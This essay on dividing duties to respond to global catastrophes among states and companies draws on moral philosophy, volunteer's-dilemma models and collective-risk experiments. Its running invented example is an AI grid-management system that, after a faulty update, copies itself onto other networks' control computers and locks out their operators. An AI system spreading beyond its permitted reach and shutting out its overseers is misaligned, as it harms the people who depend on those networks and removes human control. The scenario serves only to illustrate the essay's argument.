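# Who Must Respond to Global Catastrophic Risks: Dividing Duties among States and Companies

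## What it means to assign a duty to respond

A global catastrophic risk is an event or process that could seriously harm people worldwide. The usual examples are pandemics, asteroid impacts and nuclear war, and researchers now commonly include advanced artificial intelligence (AI). When such a danger begins, many governments and companies could help, but each has some reason to leave the work to another. The question of who must respond involves moral philosophy, law and the theory of collective action, which studies why groups fail to do what all their members want done.

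An invented case shows why it is difficult to assign a duty to respond. A company called Brill sells an AI system that manages electricity networks. After a faulty update, the system starts copying itself onto the control computers of other networks and locking out their operators. The first failures occur in a country called Corvia, and engineers expect blackouts on three continents within days. Brill's staff do not understand what they have released. A rival company, Arden, has a more capable AI model and a team that could probably use it to find and remove the copies. Corvia's government has legal authority over the infected computers, but none of its employees knows how to remove the copies.

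It is unclear who must act. Arden's directors can say that Brill should, because it caused the problem, while Brill's directors can say that Arden should, because it has the better tools. Corvia's ministers can wait for either company to make an offer, and a dozen other governments can wait for Corvia.

### Catastrophe and response

Scholars disagree about how bad an event must be to count as a global catastrophe. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for the United Nations disaster risk office and the International Science Council, Sundaram and Mani (2025) found thresholds ranging from 10 million deaths to a quarter of the world's population. Their own working definition includes events that could kill at least 10% of the world's population. Covid-19 fell far short of that, as did the 1918 influenza, which by the highest estimate killed 5.4% of the people then alive.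 Such thresholds help researchers classify events, but they are less useful to someone deciding whether to help, because nobody knows the final toll of an outbreak or a blackout when help would do the most good. A definition without a number is therefore better for assigning duties.

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes response as one of three layers of defence. Prevention lowers the chance that a catastrophe starts, response lowers the chance that it grows into a severe global one, and resilience lowers the chance that a global catastrophe ends in human extinction. Multiplying the chances that each layer fails gives the chance of extinction, so halving any one of them halves that chance. In the invented case, better testing of Brill's update would have been prevention, removing the copies is response, and hand-operated water pumps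 provide resilience.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "response" broadly to include mitigation work done in advance, whereas the UN disaster office limits it to emergency services and public assistance during and immediately after a disaster. The best definition for dividing duties lies between these two and covers detecting, warning of, containing and relieving a danger that has begun or is imminent. Deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have found on a near-term collision course would then be a response, although Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call it prevention because the asteroid has not yet done any damage. Drawing the line at imminence is practical because people who want to prevent a future disaster have years to bargain over who pays, whereas an imminent danger has a place and a deadline, and delay does harm.

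How much harm a delay does depends on how the damage grows. A large asteroid does global damage almost at once, leaving hardly any time to act after impact. Other dangers, as a nuclear war might, spread in a few steps through systems that concentrate control. Epidemics cascade. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues expect cascades to offer the most opportunities to respond, and they expect early help to be worth much more than late help when growth is exponential. Brill's runaway system is also a cascade. If the number of infected computers doubles every six hours, a day spent arguing over who should respond leaves sixteen times as many to clean.

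### Who might hold the duty, and what kind of duty it is

States are the traditional candidates for a duty to respond. They can compel others by law, raise taxes and send soldiers, and Sundaram and Mani find that responsibility for governance in smaller catastrophes has largely rested with states. In an AI emergency (a serious, fast-moving danger that an AI system causes or worsens, through misuse, accident or loss of control), companies are candidates too. Building and running AI systems takes compute, which means specialised chips and the data centres that house them. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable models of its time, will usually know more about its own models than any government ministry does. The owner of a large data centre may be able to switch off the machines running a dangerous model, even if it trains no models itself. Some companies both train frontier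 models and own large data centres.

Sundaram and Mani think it is "almost impossible to state with certainty" who the duty-bearers for global catastrophes would be, because none has happened in modern conditions and there are no data. The lack of data is a good reason for caution about predicting which bodies would take charge, but a weaker reason for leaving open which ones ought to. Records of past disasters can show who was able to help and who did, but they can't show whether the right party bore the burden, because that is a moral question.

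Part of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish a right to act from a duty to act. An agent has a right to act if acting would not be wrong, and a duty to act if holding back would be wrong. Corvia's government plainly has the right to order its network operators to disconnect, but showing that it has a duty to do so requires a further argument. Arden has no clear right to enter the infected computers without Corvia's consent, yet it may have a duty to offer its tools and ask for that consent. Even if a dozen parties have the right to help, the copies may keep spreading because a right to help does not ensure that anyone will.

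A general duty falls on everyone able to help, while an assigned duty falls on a specific agent, whom others can blame for failing to perform it. For example, everyone on a crowded beach has some duty to help a swimmer in trouble, but the lifeguard on shift has an assigned one. If the swimmer drowns, the family knows to ask what the lifeguard did. Each of the other people on the beach bears only a little of the blame, because many others were just as near.

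Philosophers also distinguish perfect duties from imperfect ones. A perfect duty is one that somebody can demand, as a lender can demand repayment. An imperfect duty leaves latitude. A person ought to give to charity, for example, but may choose when, how much and to whom. Both general and assigned duties can be perfect or imperfect. The duty not to sabotage a hospital falls on everybody, and anybody may insist on it. The trustees of a medical research foundation have an assigned duty but wide latitude over which disease to fight. Corvia, with its networks failing, needs a duty that is both assigned and perfect, so that its ministers can call a particular office and demand a particular piece of work. Arden's directors ought to do some good in the world, but that duty wouldn't help Corvia because they could choose when to fulfil it.

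The political philosopher David Miller calls the assigned kind of obligation remedial responsibility. In *Distributing responsibilities*, Miller (2001) defines being remedially responsible for a bad situation as having "a special obligation to put the bad situation right". The responsible agent, alone or with others, owes the sufferers something that other agents do not owe them equally. The agent need not have caused the situation. Arden could be remedially responsible for a blackout that Brill began, and the two could be responsible together.

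In a passage quoted by Thom Brooks, his critic and interpreter, Miller argues that it is "morally intolerable" to let remediable suffering continue, and so we are bound to hold some person or collective agent responsible for relieving it. Brooks presents the theory as a guide to which *nations* have to act, but "collective agent" is broad enough to include a company. Miller's word "hold" also implies that people assign responsibility, and they may have to choose someone where there is no obvious candidate. On this reading, the duty to relieve suffering brings with it a second duty to decide who will relieve it. Miller proposes to decide this by looking at how each agent is connected with the people in need.

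An assignment can also narrow down who has a duty without settling who must act. *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (2024) applies Miller's theory to the world's well-off, on the grounds that they have the capacity to help and a special relationship to the problem. It is useful to separate these grounds because, in the invented case, capacity is a reason to assign the duty to Arden, while a special relationship is a reason to assign it to Brill. But "the global affluent" is a very large group, and assigning the duty to them excuses the poor while still letting each affluent person wait for the others to act.

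### Why a general duty may go unperformed

People may wait for someone else to act even when they care about the outcome. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (2017), Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo give the example of commuters who pass a broken traffic signal. One phone call would be enough and would benefit every driver, but each can suppose that another has already made it. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this kind of situation as a game and shows that adding potential helpers can make it less likely that anyone helps.

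Suppose that *n* identical agents face a danger that any one of them could end. If at least one helps, every agent gains *b*. Each agent that helps loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. They choose simultaneously, without communicating, and each cares only about its own payoff. An agent does best to help if nobody else will and to hold back otherwise. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, all agents hold back with the same probability, *q*, and none could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

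An agent that helps receives *b* − *c* for certain. An agent that holds back receives *b* unless all the others hold back too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1). Agents will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are worth the same:

*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)), and therefore *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*.

The chance that all *n* agents hold back is *q*^*n*. Solving for *q* gives

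P(nobody helps) = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

The quantity *q*^(*n*−1) is what Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke (2024), in *The shirker's dilemma and the prospect of cooperation in large groups*, call a pivot probability, the chance that one agent's choice decides the outcome. In equilibrium it has to equal *c*/*b* however large the group is. In a larger group, therefore, each agent must be likelier to hold back. The chance of total failure is *q* multiplied by *c*/*b*, so it climbs as *q* climbs. With a cost of one fifth of the benefit, the formula gives these values:

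| Agents able to help | Chance that a given agent helps | Chance that nobody helps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

The chance that nobody responds never exceeds *c*/*b*, here 20%. *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations Using Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (2020) applies the same equilibrium to passers-by and injured people in a room evacuation, and there too the chance of rescue levels off as the number of bystanders grows. For a global catastrophe, though, a 20% chance that nobody responds is very bad.

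Within the model, assigning the duty to one agent solves the problem without leaving anyone worse off. Every agent in the mixed equilibrium expects *b* − *c*, because holding back is worth exactly as much as helping. If everyone knows in advance which agent is assigned to act, that agent still gets *b* − *c* and the others get *b*. The assigned agent will act without being threatened, because it knows that nobody else will and its own gain exceeds its cost. Requiring the gain to exceed the cost is a strong condition. Arden, for example, might gain very little from saving Corvia's power supply. If its private gain is smaller than its cost, it won't help whether or not it has been assigned the duty, and only conscience, payment or compulsion will change that.

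Large groups do better in experiments than the theory predicts. *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tested the game in a laboratory with groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium predicts, but it became rarer for no one to volunteer. Adding random noise to people's choices in the model could account for this. Some subjects were also much readier to volunteer than others. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments across the literature support the prediction about individuals but typically fail to support the one about the group.

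To find the people who rescue large groups, Bergstrom and colleagues gave all but one member of each group a $10 bonus. They then asked whether anybody would give up $1 so that the remaining member could have $9, or in other sessions $4 so that the member could have $6. Only the first volunteer paid. Between 15% and 36% of subjects volunteered immediately, which makes sense only for somebody who *wants* to be the helper. The share depended on the cost and on whether the experimenters announced the donors' names. Even at 15%, a random group of ten has only about a 20% chance of containing no such person, and for a group of a hundred the chance is negligible.

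These results probably offer little reassurance about states and companies. The stakes in the experiments were a few dollars, and when the cost of helping rose from $1 to $4, the share of subjects who would not help even as the only possible helper roughly doubled, from 21% to 40% in the anonymous sessions. Large crowds also do well because they are likely to include someone eager to help, but perhaps only three or four parties could stop Brill's system, too few to rely on one of them being eager.

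Those parties would not be identical either, and they could talk to each other. They could agree on who goes first, but each could also hold out for a better bargain while the copies spread. Unequal costs solve the problem only if everybody expects the agent with the lowest cost to help. If the agents still choose by chance, the agent with the lower cost helps less often. Take two agents with costs of 0.1*b* and 0.4*b*. Each must hold back just often enough to keep the *other* indifferent between helping and holding back, so the agent with the lower cost holds back 40% of the time and the agent with the higher cost only 10%. This is hard to believe as a forecast of behaviour, but it shows that the others cannot conclude from one agent's superior ability alone that they can safely stand aside.

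So far we have assumed that a single helper is enough. Peña and colleagues study the reverse case, in which a task succeeds only if no more than a fixed number of agents shirk. Their example is a hacker who attacks an organisation only after finding enough entry points that careless employees have left open. If cooperating is a small enough burden, such a group can settle into a stable state in which each member is more likely to cooperate the larger the group is. But universal shirking is also stable, and as the group grows, almost every starting point leads to it. Brill's system may pose this kind of problem if it can spread again from any data centre whose owner has failed to remove it. Naming Arden would then not be enough. Each owner would need an assigned duty to clean its own machines, and somebody would need the duty of checking that none had been missed.

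## The duty to help outsiders and how much it can demand

It makes sense to divide a duty to respond only if outsiders owe help in the first place. Corvia's neighbours might deny that they do. They did not build Brill's system, and Corvians neither vote in their elections nor pay their taxes. The standard answer is the rescue argument:

1. People face grave harm.
2. An agent can prevent that harm at reasonable cost.
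3. The fact that these people are foreigners does not cancel their claim to help.
4. Therefore the agent ought to prevent the harm.

*Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (Singer, 1972) gives the best-known argument for a duty to help outsiders. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that a person who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a life. He was writing about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, or about £52 each, and all donors together had given about £65 million. Britain had given £14.75 million, more than most countries, but its share of the unrecoverable cost of developing the Concorde airliner had already passed £275 million. Singer concluded that people in rich countries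 were wrong to treat such aid as optional charity.

Other philosophers similarly argue for a duty to stop mass atrocities by force. Steinhoff (2016) quotes some of their arguments in *Is There a Duty to Militarily Intervene to Stop a Genocide?* in order to attack them. James Pattison compares this duty with the duty to save a child from a pond, and accepts that it requires only reasonable sacrifices. Kok-Chor Tan argues that abuses severe enough to override a state's sovereignty should also oblige other states to end them. Simon Caney's defense of intervention starts from the premise that every person's basic interests matter equally.

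### Testing the premises

In an emergency, nobody knows whether mass death will happen. Singer's passer-by can see the child drowning, whereas Corvia's neighbours have only an engineer's forecast. A forecast can still support a duty. If there is a one in ten chance that a blackout will kill 10,000 people, the expected number of deaths is 1,000, and a precaution that demands little is well worth taking. But a sacrifice that would be reasonable to prevent certain deaths may be unreasonable when the chance of those deaths is remote, so uncertainty about the harm reduces the most that anyone can be required to sacrifice.

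Singer proposes two limits on the duty to help. On the stronger version of his principle, people must help until doing more would sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. They might have to keep giving until another pound would cause them as much suffering as it relieved. On the weaker version, they may stop once doing more would sacrifice anything morally significant. Either version could require a government to cancel an airliner project to fund aid. The weaker version would let it keep its own hospitals open, but the stronger one might require closing them if the money would save many more lives abroad. Singer prefers the stronger version but thinks the weaker one is enough to condemn the response to the crisis in Bengal.

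Steinhoff doubts that severe harm creates a duty to act, even when it creates a right to do so. He imagines that Jack throws a child into a dangerous river. Jill is the only person present who can swim, and Bill has a gun. Bill could save the child by forcing Jill into the water, but Steinhoff thinks this would violate her rights. If Jack could swim, Bill could force him in without wronging him, because Jack created the danger. Steinhoff concludes that the child's need alone does not remove an innocent bystander's freedom to refuse. However, the example depends heavily on the river being dangerous. If Jill could save the child by wading into a pond up to her knees, it would be much harder to see what right she had to refuse. The case is therefore better evidence for a limit on how much a duty to rescue can demand than against the rescue argument as a whole.

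In Steinhoff's second example, the rescuer runs no risk. Joan is about to shoot Paul because she dislikes his nose, and Robert can stop her only by killing her. Steinhoff thinks Robert may do so but doubts that he must, and points out that many states excuse conscientious objectors from killing. He adds that military intervention also kills bystanders, and that no Western legal system obliges people to kill a few innocents to save more. These are serious objections to a duty to wage war, but they have little bearing on a duty to share a vaccine or lend Corvia some engineers, since neither requires killing anyone.

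Being foreign may lower someone's priority for help without removing their claim to it. Singer accepts that people may judge a neighbour's needs better than a distant stranger's, which would be a practical reason to help the neighbour first. But he thinks that fast communication and trained relief workers had largely removed that reason by 1971. Steinhoff replies that partiality is compatible with equal moral worth. A parent who can save only one of two drowning children does not toss a coin before choosing her own. But if her own child were already safe, her special duty to that child would not excuse letting the other one drown.

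### When helping costs a great deal

Steinhoff accepts that people ought to help when doing so requires little sacrifice. When the sacrifice is large, he denies that they have any duty to help, even one that other considerations outweigh. He bases this on whether people who fail to help owe compensation afterwards. Mercenaries who sign a contract to protect a minority group from genocide may be right not to come if they are needed in another conflict where they have also promised help and far more lives are at stake. They still owe the group compensation, because their duty to it survived even though a stronger duty overrode it. But a passer-by who lets a stranger die because the rescue would have meant losing an arm owes no compensation, so Steinhoff infers that she never had a duty to rescue the stranger.

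A critic might be wary of resting so much on compensation, because other cases give odd results. A lifeguard who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers owes no compensation to the other's family, yet it is natural to think that she had some duty to each swimmer when she ran into the water. Steinhoff could answer that the lifeguard's only duty was to save one of the two. But then we must settle what her duty was before we can interpret the fact that she owes no compensation, so that fact can't by itself show what her duty was. Steinhoff also allows for duties that correspond to nobody's rights, such as a duty that an owner may have to feed a dog even if dogs have no rights. Neglecting such a duty need not give anybody a claim to compensation.

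The dispute affects what a state owes the victims of an emergency after staying out of it. If the heavy burden of helping merely outweighed its duty, the state may still owe them something, perhaps help with rebuilding. If the burden meant that there was no duty, it owes them nothing. On either view, a state that is allowed to refuse the most demanding kind of help may still have to provide a less demanding kind. Steinhoff himself notes that a government can refuse to send troops and still try other means.

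It also matters who bears the cost. John Lango, another defender of intervention, argued that a soldier's death can be an excessive cost for the soldier but not for the state. A state could then have a duty to intervene even if none of its citizens had a duty to fight. Steinhoff calls this illogical. If ten bystanders can save a swimmer only if one of them risks his life, and none has to take that risk, the ten have no duty to save the swimmer.

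This seems right for risks to life, which a group can't divide into small pieces, but a group can divide money. If a response costs $5 billion and a country has 50 million people, the average cost is $100 each. No citizen could reasonably pay the whole bill, but together they could pay it without anyone coming near a plausible ceiling. Much of what is needed to stop Brill's system, such as engineers' time and the use of computers, could be divided in the same way. A smaller part of the work might be dangerous, such as repairing a substation while the runaway software controls it. Steinhoff's argument gives a government good reason to look for volunteers for that part, and he accepts that soldiers may consent to risks they had no duty to take.

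His last argument about cost is that military intervention is an expensive way to save lives. A leader who wants to save as many strangers as possible could save many more by spending the same money on food and medicine. For a global catastrophe, the same comparison may favor intervening. If early containment would stop an epidemic from killing millions, a leader with that aim should pay for it. The argument is stronger against an expensive response to a small or unlikely danger, and a government would need actual figures to make the comparison.

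### Governments as trustees

Ministers, unlike private donors, spend public money, so many people regard a government as a trustee for its citizens, with duties to them that it does not owe to outsiders. Steinhoff gives the example of public health services, which citizens rightly expect to serve them before the rest of the world. A minister in a neighbouring country could say that she sympathises with Corvia but has no authority to spend her citizens' money on its power stations.

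The usual reply is that a global danger threatens her citizens too. Brill's system may soon reach their power stations, and an epidemic abroad may soon spread to them. A loyal trustee therefore has to act, whatever she thinks about foreigners. This reply can persuade people who reject the rescue argument, but it fails in several kinds of case.

A worldwide danger can still spare a particular country. An island with its own electricity grid might make itself safe by disconnecting a few cables, which would cost far less than removing the runaway system everywhere. A government that considered only its own citizens would protect the island and leave Corvia without power.

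Each exposed country can have too little at stake to justify acting alone. Suppose that ten equal countries each expect to lose $10 million, and that a $30 million operation would prevent all the losses. Together they would gain a net $70 million. But a trustee who paid for the whole operation would spend $30 million to save her own citizens $10 million, so none of the ten would do it alone. And if she expects another country to step in, loyalty to her citizens gives her a reason to wait, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

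A better reply starts from the duties of the citizens themselves. If each of them ought to help strangers when the burden is small, a government that spends a small amount per head on a rescue is carrying out its citizens' duty for them. A trustee may favour her beneficiaries, but she must also pay their debts. This reply applies even if the danger doesn't cross a border, but only while the burden on citizens stays small, so it justifies lending engineers more easily than it justifies a long blackout at home.

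Steinhoff suggests another way trusteeship might require help. A government ought to respond to its citizens' ideals as well as their material interests, so overwhelming public support for a rescue could oblige it to act. He acknowledges that this duty would exist more for the sake of the citizens than for the people they want to save. Corvia also could not rely on it, because the duty would disappear if the public lost interest.

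### When other states refuse

Suppose everyone accepts a duty to help and agrees how to divide it. Five states face a task that takes 100 units of effort, and each has a fair share of 20. A fair share is the part of the total burden that an agent would bear if everyone did what they ought to do. If two of the five refuse to contribute, 40 units will be left undone unless the other three do more.

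The legal philosopher Liam Murphy gives the best-known defence of stopping at the fair share. He treats helping others as a shared project and thinks that one participant's wrongdoing should not increase what the rest have to do. On his view, each of the three willing states owes only 20 units. If they had to take up the slack, each would owe about 33 units. That duty could still be limited by a ceiling on how much each state must contribute, which the last row of the table assumes is 30 units.

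| What the willing states owe | Units from each | Units done | Units left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their fair share | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| All of the slack | 33⅓ | 100 | 0 |
| The slack, up to a ceiling of 30 | 30 | 90 | 10 |

A fair-share cap and a cost ceiling both limit what an agent owes, so they are easy to confuse. The cap depends on what other agents ought to do, while the ceiling depends on how the cost compares with the harm. A rich state may reach its cap long before paying causes it hardship, and a poor state may reach its ceiling before it has paid its fair share.

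David Miller largely agrees with Murphy about what justice requires. He holds the defaulting states responsible for the remaining harm. In his view, the three willing states might act well by doing more out of humanity, but it would not be unjust of them to stop. Anja Karnein defends a duty to take up the slack. She accepts that it is unfair for the three to do more than the two defaulters, but thinks this gives them a complaint against the defaulters and does not excuse them from helping the victims. Zofia Stemplowska also argues that people can owe more than their fair share when others default.

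Singer had considered a version of the cap in 1972. The argument was that if everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so it seems nobody has to give more than £5. He replied that the premise is about what would happen *if* everyone gave, whereas the conclusion is about a world where most people give nothing. He also asked whether anyone's duty to pull a child from a pond would be weaker because other people were standing by.

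Singer argues that what a person owes depends partly on what others have given or will probably give, so this reasoning need not lead everyone to give too much. Later donors can see how much is still needed. People would give too much only if many gave at once, mistakenly believing that others weren't giving. That could easily happen in a fast emergency, so it is useful for states to tell each other quickly what they are sending.

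The cap is least plausible when the task is all or nothing. If 60 units feed 60% of the refugees, the three states have done a lot of good even if they stop there. But if beating Brill's system takes all 100 units, 60 units achieve nothing, and each state has wasted 20. A state could then sensibly spend 33 units or nothing, but not 20.

McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, describes a related difficulty for theories of climate justice. These theories usually start from a limit on warming, then divide the work of staying below it on the assumption that everyone will do their part. They hardly discuss catastrophe, because full compliance would prevent it. When states default, catastrophe becomes possible again. McLaughlin mainly examines what protesters may then do, but the point also counts against a strict cap on duties, because the shares that the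 remaining states were originally assigned are no longer enough to stay below the limit.

Defenders of the cap can reply that a duty to take up the slack rewards bad behaviour. If the two defaulters know that the other three states will finish the job, they save 20 units each and lose nothing. A right to reimbursement would remove the reward. The three willing states each do an extra 13⅓ units, for a total of 40, which is exactly what the defaulters owe. The willing states can therefore finish the work now and claim the money later. This only deters default if somebody can make the defaulters pay, which is hard when they are states. Still, deaths caused by delay in an emergency cannot be reversed, while an unfair division of costs can, at least in principle, be corrected. That seems a strong reason to take up the slack first, within the cost ceiling, and argue about repayment afterwards.

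States sometimes delay on the grounds that nobody has yet agreed on the shares. According to a well-known argument in climate ethics, this doesn't excuse a state that ranks high on every plausible measure of responsibility and wealth, because such a state knows that it has to start, even if it doesn't know where its duty ends. For example, if three rival formulas assign a state 15, 20 and 30 units, it owes at least 15 under all of them and can begin while the negotiators argue about the rest. The argument is even simpler for an agent that is still making the danger worse. Brill ought to stop distributing its faulty update whatever anyone else agrees to do. The argument is less helpful when one of the formulas assigns a state nothing, since that state does need to know which formula is right.

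### Experiments on shared danger

Economists and biologists have tested whether people pay their shares when they all stand to lose. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment with groups of six people, each of whom was given €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing that money, depending on the session.

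A player who paid a fair share of €20, or €2 a round, kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid, each player would keep an average of €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%, so success was clearly better for everyone financially only at the highest risk. Most groups across the three versions failed. Even at 90%, only about half reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018), which repeated that version as a baseline for its study of unequal wealth. The shared danger of losing most of their money was not enough to make players cooperate reliably.

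Those players at least knew how much the group had to pay. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examined what happens when people don't know this. In the experiment, 400 students played in 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute by buying up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students first announced a target for the group and a pledge of their own, neither binding, and then all bought their chips at the same time.

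In other sessions, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, or both were random. A computerised wheel set the actual values after the students had paid.

| What the students knew | Average chips per group | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and threshold | 151 | Eight avoided the loss |
| Threshold only | 156 | Ten avoided the loss |
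| Loss only | 77 | None avoided it, and one had a 7% chance |
| Neither | 80 | None avoided it, and three had chances of 9% to 20% |

The payoffs explain most of this. When the threshold was known to be 150, each student's equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine had bought theirs, the last student could spend €6 to avoid losing €15. When the threshold was unknown, each chip after the hundredth reduced the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction was worth €0.15 to each student, and the bonus added €0.05. A €1 chip returned €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group. A minister who counts only the benefits to her own citizens has the same reason to hold back as the student did.

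Students reliably kept their pledges only when the threshold was certain. In those sessions, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer. Two groups failed despite a certain threshold, each because one student bought far fewer chips than pledged. Everyone bought chips at the same time, so the other nine could not make up the shortfall.

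A later experiment, reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), gave people more time to adjust. In it, 240 people played a ten-round game in groups of six, with $40 each. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 had an average 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while groups told only that it lay between $0 and $240 had a 42% chance. An earlier study with the same two conditions had found chances of 100% and about 42%.

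Uncertainty did less damage here than in Barrett and Dannenberg's game, where groups with an unknown threshold had almost no chance of reaching it. Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that repeated rounds weaken the effect, but part of the difference is arithmetic. Their uncertain groups paid in about $101 on average, and $101 out of a possible $240 gives a 42% chance. The 77 chips in the earlier game gave no chance because the threshold could not be below 100.

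Some groups received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range for the threshold to $108 to $132. Their average chance of being safe rose to 61%, but with only ten groups per condition this could have been luck. Paying $22 per person would have made these groups completely safe. Only two of the ten paid that much in total, and the average was just above $20 per person, a fair share of the *expected* threshold. A warning that narrowed the range to $84 to $156 did not help.

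Hurlstone and colleagues also describe an experiment that comes closer to the problem of slack. For the first three rounds, software made three players in each group pay the maximum, leaving them poor, and the other three pay nothing, leaving them rich. After that, players chose how much to pay. When they could not communicate, the rich players kept giving much less than the poor ones. When players could announce their intended payments, the rich ones signalled that they would make up for their wealth, the poor ones trusted them, and groups avoided catastrophe much more often. This is modest support for letting some states go first on a promise that others will contribute later.

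None of these success rates should be read as forecasts about governments, because the players were students and other members of university communities, spending money that researchers had just given them. Ministers spend taxpayers' money, answer to voters and know that they will meet the same governments again. They can also punish default, which the players in these games could not do. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty to protect the ozone layer, which used trade restrictions against countries that stayed out.

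The games also leave out the people the rescue argument is about, because every player was both in danger and able to contribute. The results therefore bear on whether a common threat makes states cooperate to protect themselves, but they can't show how much a safe country would pay to help Corvia.

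## Capacity to help and the kind of task

Working out a fair share requires a rule for dividing the burden. An obvious rule is what Miller calls the capacity principle, which assigns remedial responsibilities to agents according to their capacity to discharge them. When a child is drowning off a crowded beach, the strongest swimmer should go in. By the same reasoning, Arden should deal with Brill's system.

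### Effectiveness against cost

Miller noticed that "capacity" covers both how effectively an agent can help and how much helping would burden it, and that the most effective agent may not be the least burdened. The strongest swimmer on a beach, for example, may be fearful and find a rescue far more distressing than a slightly weaker swimmer would. Miller doubts that the stronger swimmer is obviously the one who must go. He thinks we have to weigh effectiveness against burden before we can say who has the greatest capacity in the morally relevant sense.

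Ballivian's blog essay *The Capacity to Aid* (2019) replies that capacity doesn't depend on how burdensome it is to help. In the essay's example, two people on a beach are equally sure to save a child, but one is wearing work clothes that the water would ruin. Ballivian thinks they have the same capacity and equally strong duties. On this view, fear would reduce a swimmer's capacity only if it made him freeze, since the child might then drown. This is a reasonable point about the word "capacity", but if only one of the two has to get wet, it would be odd to send the one in work clothes. Ballivian allows that the burden of helping may matter in some other way, so the disagreement is partly about whether to count it as part of capacity or separately.

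It matters more when the most effective helper would also lose the most. Suppose the blackout in Corvia kills 300 people a day, and a third company, Calder, could also remove the copies. Arden would need two days and would lose $400 million because it would have to withdraw its model from paying customers. Calder would need three days and lose $20 million. Choosing Arden would save 300 more people for an extra $380 million, or about $1.3 million per life, and most people would probably choose it. But if Calder needed only an hour longer than Arden, choosing Arden would save about 12 more people, at roughly $30 million each. Someone who weighs cost in Miller's way might then choose Calder, especially if the money could save many more lives elsewhere.

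Hjorthen (2017), in *Who Should Intervene?*, gives cost a smaller role. He discusses which states should use force to stop mass atrocities, but his definition of ability applies to other emergencies too. An agent is able to help if it would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up, and its ability is greater the more it would contribute. A government's reluctance to send engineers therefore does not make it unable to send them. A country that could never run a whole rescue may also be able to help by doing a useful part of it.

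Hjorthen gives two reasons for not weighing cost against ability in a mass atrocity. First, a state's costs depend on what it should contribute, which can't be determined without first judging what it can do. Second, the harm is so severe that protecting the victims should take priority. Cost then matters only for setting a limit above which an agent may refuse, and for choosing between agents that would protect the victims equally well.

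On this view, Arden must act even when Calder is only an hour slower, unless $400 million is above Arden's ceiling. Whether that is acceptable depends on how we set the ceiling. A loss of $400 million may look reasonable compared with all the deaths in the blackout, but it looks very high compared with the dozen deaths that Arden would prevent and Calder would not. The second comparison seems better because Calder would save everyone else anyway. It also brings Hjorthen's verdict close to Miller's. Corvia's ministers won't have any of these figures on the first day. They could sensibly ask the most effective helper first and let it show that the cost would be excessive, since people would die during a long comparison of costs.

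### Three ways that efforts combine

Hjorthen also observes that skill in aerial surveillance helps little if a mission needs troops on the ground. An agent's capacity is always for a particular task, and tasks differ in how the efforts of several helpers combine.

Economists had traditionally assumed that contributions to a shared good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other important possibilities. Under his "best-shot" rule, the result equals the largest single contribution, and under his "weakest-link" rule it equals the smallest. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applies the same distinctions to global problems. Deflecting an asteroid is a best-effort task, because one successful mission protects everyone. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link task, because the virus can spread again from the last country that harbours it. Limiting climate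 change is a total-effort task, because every country's cuts in emissions add up.

Suppose states A, B and C contribute 10, 6 and 2 units of effort. The table shows what they achieve together and what one more unit from each would add.

| Kind of task | Result | One more from A | One more from B | One more from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-effort (maximum) | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakest-link (minimum) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
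| Total-effort (sum) | 18 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the best-effort task, A should act. If A is certain to succeed, efforts by B and C add nothing, so those states would do better to stay out and perhaps pay some of A's costs. But if A's attempt has a 70% chance of working and an independent attempt by B has a 50% chance, the chance that at least one works is 85%. B is then worth having as a backup when failure would be disastrous.

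In the weakest-link task, C needs help. Extra work by A on its own territory does not improve the result. If A can transfer 4 of its units to C, all three states contribute 6 and the result triples, even though the total is still 18. A has the greatest capacity here too, but it has to use that capacity inside C, with C's agreement. C usually has to do some of the work itself, because outsiders cannot simply take over its clinics or power stations.

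In the total-effort task, a unit is equally useful whoever supplies it, so the states should start with the units that cost least. No state is as indispensable as in the other tasks. If C drops out, the result falls only from 18 to 16, so C can easily excuse itself, and a hundred small states could do the same.

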